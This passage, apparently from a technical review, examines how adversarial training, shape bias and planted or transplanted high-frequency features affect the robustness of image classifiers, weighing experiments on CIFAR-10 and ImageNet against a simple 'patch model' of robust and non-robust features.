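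The fourth row shows the method Li and colleagues proposed. They trained on cue-conflict images and gave each one a mixed label, weighted 80% to the shape and 20% to the texture. This improved both scores, so learning more about shape doesn't necessarily make a network more fragile.

A single-step attack is weak, so the higher figures in the last column might be lower under PGD. Gavrikov and Keuper used PGD on their 48 ResNet-50s. Among the networks without adversarial training, shape bias did not correlate significantly with accuracy under attack. Among the adversarially trained ones, robustness was highest at a shape bias of about 50% and lower on either side. If texture were the fragile cue and shape the robust one, the networks that relied least on texture should have been the most robust.

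Studies of common image corruptions also give little support to the idea that increasing shape bias generally makes networks more robust. *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?* (2021) found that training on edge maps raised shape bias more than training on stylised images did, but didn't consistently improve robustness to corruptions. In *Clarifying Myths About the Relationship Between Shape Bias, Accuracy, and Robustness* (2024), networks with a higher shape bias were usually more robust to changes of style but less robust to noise.

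Stylised images differ from photographs by large, visible amounts, and training on them does not involve searching for the small change that would most increase the network's error. A network trained on them can learn to ignore brushstrokes and still react strongly to a faint false edge. Adversarial training penalises strong reactions to small changes, both in features that detect outlines and in those that detect textures such as fur.

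Shape bias is also a poor measure of how much a network relies on low frequencies. Geirhos and colleagues found that blur was the only kind of distortion that hurt their Stylized-ImageNet network more than the standard one, possibly because the Stylized-ImageNet network relied on sharp edges. Gavrikov and Keuper likewise found that the Stylized-ImageNet network kept less of its accuracy than the standard ResNet-50 when high frequencies were filtered out of the images (56% against 63%), although its shape bias was much higher (81% against 21%).

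## Planting and transplanting fine detail in real images

In the patch model, the weak feature of a class is the same vector in every input. Anyone who knows that vector can add it, remove it or swap it for another class's, whatever else the input contains. Experimenters can give photographs such a feature by adding a pattern that depends on the label. They can also move the fine detail in one photograph to another. If natural fine detail were the patch model's weak feature, it should behave like the added patterns.

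### Patterns added to photographs

Ortiz-Jimenez, de Jorge and colleagues (2022), in *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features*, gave each CIFAR-10 class y its own pattern v(y) and added it to every image of that class with strength β:

$$\tilde{x} = x + \beta\, v(y)$$

They built the patterns from the lowest-frequency waves of the DCT and rounded every value to +1 or −1, which gives coarse blocks and stripes. With β = 8/255, the pattern changes every pixel by eight brightness steps. The pattern's strength is known, unlike that of a natural feature, so one can compare it directly with the attacker's budget.

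They tested each network on images with the right pattern, ordinary images, and images with another class's pattern. With β = 8/255, standard training gave almost perfect accuracy with the right pattern, chance accuracy on ordinary images, and almost zero accuracy with the wrong pattern. The network had learned the pattern and almost nothing about the animals and vehicles, as Li and Li's theorem on standard training predicts.

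A network adversarially trained with PGD at 6/255 used both sources of information. Its accuracy was higher with the right pattern and lower with the wrong one than with no pattern, but it stayed above chance in all three tests.

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues then varied β, using a form of adversarial training that takes a single gradient step and needs less compute. When the pattern was weaker than the budget, the network did not use it and was about as accurate as on ordinary CIFAR-10. When the pattern was stronger than the budget, the network relied on it and clean accuracy reached 100%.

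A short calculation shows why the change need not come exactly at the budget. Take two classes with patterns u and −u, where u has length 1, and a classifier that looks only at the direction u. Its score is

$$u^\top \tilde{x} = u^\top x + y\beta$$

The photograph contributes the first term, which can point the wrong way by as much as some amount γ. The classifier withstands every ℓ2 attack of size ε only if

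$$\beta \ge \varepsilon + \gamma$$

In the patch model, γ is only noise because the weak feature has its own slot. Photographs have most of their power at low frequencies, so γ is large for a coarse pattern. A coarse pattern slightly stronger than the budget is therefore not robust on its own, and an adversarially trained network has to use the photograph as well.

To test this explanation, the group removed everything in each photograph that lay along the planted patterns before adding them. The mixed behaviour disappeared. Networks relied only on the photograph when the pattern was weaker than the budget, and only on the pattern when the pattern was stronger. The planted feature therefore behaves as the patch model predicts when, as in that model, nothing else in the image lies along its direction.

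Planted patterns can also hurt accuracy when the test images lack them. In *Better Safe Than Sorry*, Tao, Feng and colleagues (2021) studied attacks that slightly perturb correctly labelled training images to ruin a network's accuracy on unaltered ones. Adversarial training largely restored accuracy under six such attacks. The group attributes this to adversarial training stopping the network from relying too much on non-robust features.

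### Whether the planted frequency matters

The patterns of Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues are coarse, so the predictive features that adversarial training discards don't have to be fine detail. But rounding the waves to +1 and −1 gave the patterns sharp edges, which a network could have used to recognise them.

The Gaussian model suggests that this matters a good deal. A pattern of hard-edged stripes with one cycle across a 32-pixel image contains waves with 1, 3, 5 and so on up to 15 cycles, and the wave with n cycles has roughly 1/n of the amplitude of the first. Under the 1/f² rule, the standard deviation of the photographs' own variation at n cycles also falls roughly as 1/n. Each of the eight waves therefore provides about the same evidence, and the one-cycle wave accounts for only about an eighth of the total. A smooth version of the patterns would have been a better test of low frequencies.

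A second set of patterns avoids this difficulty. The group gave each class a random arrangement of +1s and −1s, which has power at every frequency, and repeated the one-step training with a budget of 6/255. As β increased, the results changed in the same way as before. With the coarse patterns, the group also got similar results on CIFAR-100, SVHN, Tiny ImageNet and a 100-class subset of ImageNet. The strength of the pattern relative to the budget mattered in every case, and no particular frequency was necessary.

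Standard networks are more selective about direction than the patch model allows. In *Neural Anisotropy Directions*, Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020) ranked input directions by how sensitive an untrained network's output is to them, averaged over random starting weights. They then took two neighbouring directions in the ranking and replaced each CIFAR-10 training image's content along them with a faint code for its class. The code had a strength of 0.05 in each direction and colour channel, and it always identified the class.

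A ResNet-18 trained on these images had very low accuracy on ordinary test photographs when the code lay along the top-ranked directions, so it had relied on the code. When an equally strong code lay along the lowest-ranked directions, the network classified ordinary photographs almost as well as usual, which shows that it used the code only in directions that suited its architecture.

The ranking did not run simply from low to high frequency, and the ResNet-18's top directions each combined several separate frequencies. In the patch model, by contrast, every slot is equally easy to learn from, and only the size and number of the features matter. Ortega Caro and colleagues' experiments with planted patterns in linear networks also showed that architecture affects which signals a network picks up.

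### When an attack's spectrum misleads

In single-step adversarial training, a network sometimes gains robustness for several epochs (passes through the training data) and then loses all of it within a few iterations, which is called catastrophic overfitting. On ordinary CIFAR-10, this happens with a perturbation budget of 8/255. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues could cause it at 4/255 and 6/255 by planting patterns about as strong as the budget.

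At first the network combined the pattern with the photograph, as it did under PGD. This made its loss an increasingly nonlinear function of the input. A single-step attack relies on the loss being nearly linear, so the attack stopped finding damaging perturbations, and around the eighth epoch the network went back to relying on the pattern alone. Li and Li's theorem also uses a one-step attack, but their network does not revert in this way.

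Before the failure, the perturbations had mostly low frequencies and partly matched the planted patterns. Afterwards, the single-step perturbations moved to high frequencies and matched the patterns no better than random vectors, even though the network now depended on those patterns more than before. PGD still fooled the network, but its perturbations no longer matched the patterns either.

In this rare case, the experimenters knew what the network was using, and the attack's spectrum pointed to the wrong frequencies. The network's training had broken down, and perturbations against standard and PGD-trained networks usually do follow predictive directions. Still, the result is a reason for caution about inferring a feature's frequency from an attack alone.

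Removing high frequencies from the training images prevented the failure at a budget of 8/255 but not at 16/255. At 8/255, with no planted patterns, low-pass filtering raised the one-step network's accuracy under attack from 0% to 47.0%, close to the 49.7% that PGD training reached on the same images. At 16/255, accuracy stayed at 0% however much the group filtered the images. The group suggests that some low-frequency features are robust at 8/255 but not at 16/255.

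### Removing natural features from the training set

*Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries* (2020) planted features only in synthetic vectors, which had 100 dimensions, with one predictive direction and noise in the rest. The researchers measured the margin, the smallest ℓ2 change in a given set of directions that alters the network's classification. The median margin was 2.5 along the predictive direction and 102 within three noise directions, so the network was easy to fool only along the direction that helped it classify.

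For real images, they removed features instead of adding them. They trained a DenseNet-121, a convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 images that kept only a 16 × 16 square of low-frequency DCT waves. The network became almost insensitive to high frequencies. The same thing happened when they continued training a network on filtered images after it had been trained on normal ones, so a network stops relying on such features soon after they disappear from the data.

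They also reversed the order of the frequencies in the images and trained new networks. On MNIST and ImageNet, standard networks normally have small margins at low frequencies and large ones at high frequencies. After the reversal, this pattern largely reversed. The architecture was the same, so the difference must come from which frequencies hold the images' predictive information.

Their results for adversarial training are harder to reconcile with the patch model. The margins grew most at high frequencies on all three datasets, as expected if a network stops using fine features. In Li and Li's account, the attack causes this by erasing the weak features from the training images. But the perturbations the researchers recorded during adversarial training on CIFAR-10 had hardly any high-frequency content at any stage. The attack seems to have made the network stop using fine detail without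 removing much of it from the images.

The high-frequency phase may have been too short to appear in measurements taken once per epoch. The researchers suggest another explanation, that moving training images slightly in one direction can change whether a network uses a different direction. They showed this with synthetic data in which a straight line could separate the classes along a small feature, while the classes alternated along a large one. The network almost ignored the small feature when its size was below 0.2 and used only that feature when its size was above 0.5, although the large feature had not changed. Features in the patch model also compete, but the attack affects each one in its own slot.

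### Photographs that only one network gets right

All these interventions used patterns chosen by the experimenters or removed a whole range of frequencies from the training set. Zhang and colleagues instead used already trained networks to study natural detail. In the filtering experiment described earlier, they also tested the standard ResNet-50 on ImageNet photographs that it had misclassified but the adversarially trained ResNet-50 had classified correctly.

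| Correct before filtering | Photographs | Waves kept | Standard network's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network only | 5,002 | Up to 30 cycles | 100% → 23.7% |
| Robust network only | 2,140 | Up to 50 cycles | 0% → 31.8% |
| Both networks | 33,071 | Up to 50 cycles | 100% → 85.1% |

The second row shows the new finding. Zhang and colleagues conclude that fine detail in these 2,140 photographs misleads the standard network, and they call such detail a "natural jammer". In the patch model, the equivalent would be a photograph whose weak features happen to belong to another class.

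The way they chose the groups makes the conclusion uncertain. Accuracy can only rise in a group that starts at 0% and only fall in one that starts at 100%. Suppose 8,000 photographs are so ambiguous that each network's answer is a coin toss. The robust network will be right and the standard network wrong on about 2,000 of them. If an irrelevant change to the images randomizes both networks' answers again, the standard network will get about half of those 2,000 right, even though nothing in the original images had misled it.

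Networks disagree mostly about borderline images, though their answers on real images are not random. In *Trivial or impossible* (2021), variants of a ResNet-18 all classified 48.2% of ImageNet images correctly and all misclassified another 14.3%. Every difference between the networks came from the remaining 37.5%.

A fair baseline would use two standard networks that differ only in their random starting weights. Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021), in *No One Representation to Rule Them All*, included such pairs when counting the images that only one of two networks gets right, and found that the number grows as the training methods become less alike. For the baseline, one could filter the images on which the two networks disagree and count the errors that disappear. Only recovery beyond that amount would be evidence of misleading detail, and Zhang and colleagues did not make this comparison.

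Another of their tests suggests that much of the recovery isn't specific to high frequencies. The standard network also recovered some of the 2,140 photographs when they painted over a 2% border, which left the fine detail in the rest of each picture untouched.

At 50 cycles, the filter corrected about 680 of the 2,140 errors but caused about 4,900 new ones among the photographs that both networks had classified correctly. Even if fine detail sometimes misleads the standard network, it helps much more often.

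### Moving the detail to another photograph

Zhang and colleagues then tested whether the misleading detail would mislead the network elsewhere. They took the high frequencies from a photograph x_j that only the robust network got right, and the low frequencies from a photograph x_c that both networks got right. With L as a low-pass filter that keeps waves up to 50 cycles, the combined image is

$$x_{\text{hybrid}} = L x_c + (x_j - L x_j)$$

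The standard network had mislabeled x_j, and it gave the combined image that same wrong label in only 0.17% of cases, averaged over five random pairings. Guessing among 1,000 classes would match that label about 0.1% of the time. When the experimenters split a photograph and recombined its two parts, the network repeated its original error 99.9% of the time. This control confirms that the procedure doesn't damage images, but it doesn't test how the detail acts in a different picture.

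In the patch model, by contrast, replacing all of an input's weak features with those of another class makes a standard network predict that class almost every time, even with the strong features intact. The ImageNet waves above 50 cycles therefore can't be the patch model's weak features for this network.

The result is weaker evidence about whether the detail misled the network in its original photograph. The receiving photograph kept its own coarse content, which is usually enough to identify it. In that group, the standard network was 85.1% accurate from those frequencies alone. Removing the detail also corrected fewer than a third of the original errors, so most of the donated detail may never have favoured the wrong class.

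Under other conditions, natural detail transplanted into another picture can determine the class a network predicts, at least on CIFAR-10. Li, Ortega Caro and colleagues tested an ordinary network on hybrid CIFAR-10 images. When the cutoff was low, the network predicted the class of the photograph that supplied the high frequencies. That test had only ten classes, and with a low cutoff the transplanted part includes middle frequencies as well as fine detail.

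Zhang and colleagues explain the failed transplant by "spectral-spatial locking", meaning that fine detail misleads a network only when it lines up with particular structures in the image. A more direct test would keep the same photograph and shift only its high frequencies by a few pixels. If the error disappeared, the loss of alignment would be the likely reason, since the photograph's coarse cues would be unchanged.

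### What a small crop changes

As further evidence of locking, Zhang and colleagues cropped 2% from the photographs, enlarged them to their original size and sorted them again. Of the 2,140 photographs that only the robust network had classified correctly, 738 (about a third) left the group, and 873 others joined it. The researchers call this a paradox because the crop changes which photographs are in the group but hardly changes the group's size.

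In the coin-toss example, the group's size also stays stable while its members change. After a second toss, about 1,500 of the 2,000 photographs leave the group and about 1,500 others replace them. We would expect this pattern from borderline pictures, with or without misleading detail. Some photographs also leave because the robust network now gets them wrong, not because the standard network now gets them right.

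The crop preserves the proposed alignment because it moves fine and coarse content together, so a hair stays on the same part of the cat. But it also shifts the detail on the pixel grid, by about two pixels near the edges. That is half a cycle for a wave with 56 cycles across the picture, which repeats every four pixels, and almost nothing for a wave with three cycles. The crop could therefore affect a network that is sensitive to exact pixel positions even if alignment within the picture didn't matter.

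Which photographs are in the group also depends on the network. Zhang and colleagues measured the overlap between two groups as the number of photographs in both divided by the number in either. The overlap was between 0.40 and 0.47 when they changed only the budget used in adversarial training. It was usually below 0.15 between architectures, though unrelated groups of this size would overlap by only about 0.02. If the cause were a fixed weak feature in the photograph, as in the patch model, different standard networks should fail on mostly the same photographs.

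### Robust and non-robust features in the same pattern

The patch model puts strong and weak features in different patches. In *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) proposed that many non-robust features are small parts of larger, robust patterns. For example, a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers may be easy to alter but belong to a larger shape that is hard to alter. They call such features entangled, and contrast them with dataset artifacts unrelated to the visible object.

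To test this, they combined the two methods of Ilyas and colleagues. They trained networks on relabelled adversarial examples and tested them on "robust" images rebuilt from an adversarially trained network's representation. If robust and non-robust features were independent, the networks should have done no better than chance.

To control for the leakage Goh found, they also trained networks with a fixed permutation of the classes, which should push accuracy on the rebuilt images below chance. The last two columns show accuracy on images rebuilt from networks with two different ℓ2 training budgets.

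| Dataset (chance) | Relabelling | Ordinary photographs | Rebuilt, ε = 1/4 | Rebuilt, ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10%) | Random | 46.8% | 22.1% | 21.4% |
| CIFAR-10 (10%) | Fixed permutation | 21.9% | 12.8% | 13.2% |
| ImageNet-9 (11.1%) | Random | 49.2% | 24.6% | 31.4% |
| ImageNet-9 (11.1%) | Fixed permutation | 38.3% | 21.8% | 23.7% |

On ImageNet-9, which has nine broad animal classes at 64 × 64 pixels, the permuted networks scored about twice chance on the rebuilt images, and leakage can't explain that result. On CIFAR-10, which most of the frequency measurements used, they scored only about three points above chance, so the evidence for entanglement is much weaker there.

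The non-robust features that *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* found in such rebuilt images could also account for some of the accuracy.

Springer and colleagues tested whether perturbations made against one network could make networks of other architectures give a chosen wrong answer. Perturbations made against a standard ResNet-50 were largely ineffective, even with an ℓ2 budget of 2. Those made against a very slightly robust ResNet-50, trained with a budget of about 1/16, worked far better. This is another difference from the patch model, in which one attack works on every standard network because they all learn the same weak feature. Springer and colleagues think that standard networks trained on real images each learn a different selection of small parts from the same larger patterns.

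Entanglement would also help explain why a transplant fails. The sharp edge of an ear consists of waves at many frequencies whose light and dark bands line up there. A filter at 50 cycles separates the fine waves from the coarse ones, and in another photograph the fine waves form a faint outline with no ear beneath it. A planted pattern avoids this problem because it is complete on its own and identical in every image of its class. Planted signals therefore behave largely as they do in the patch model, while the effect of natural fine detail seems to depend on the rest of the picture.
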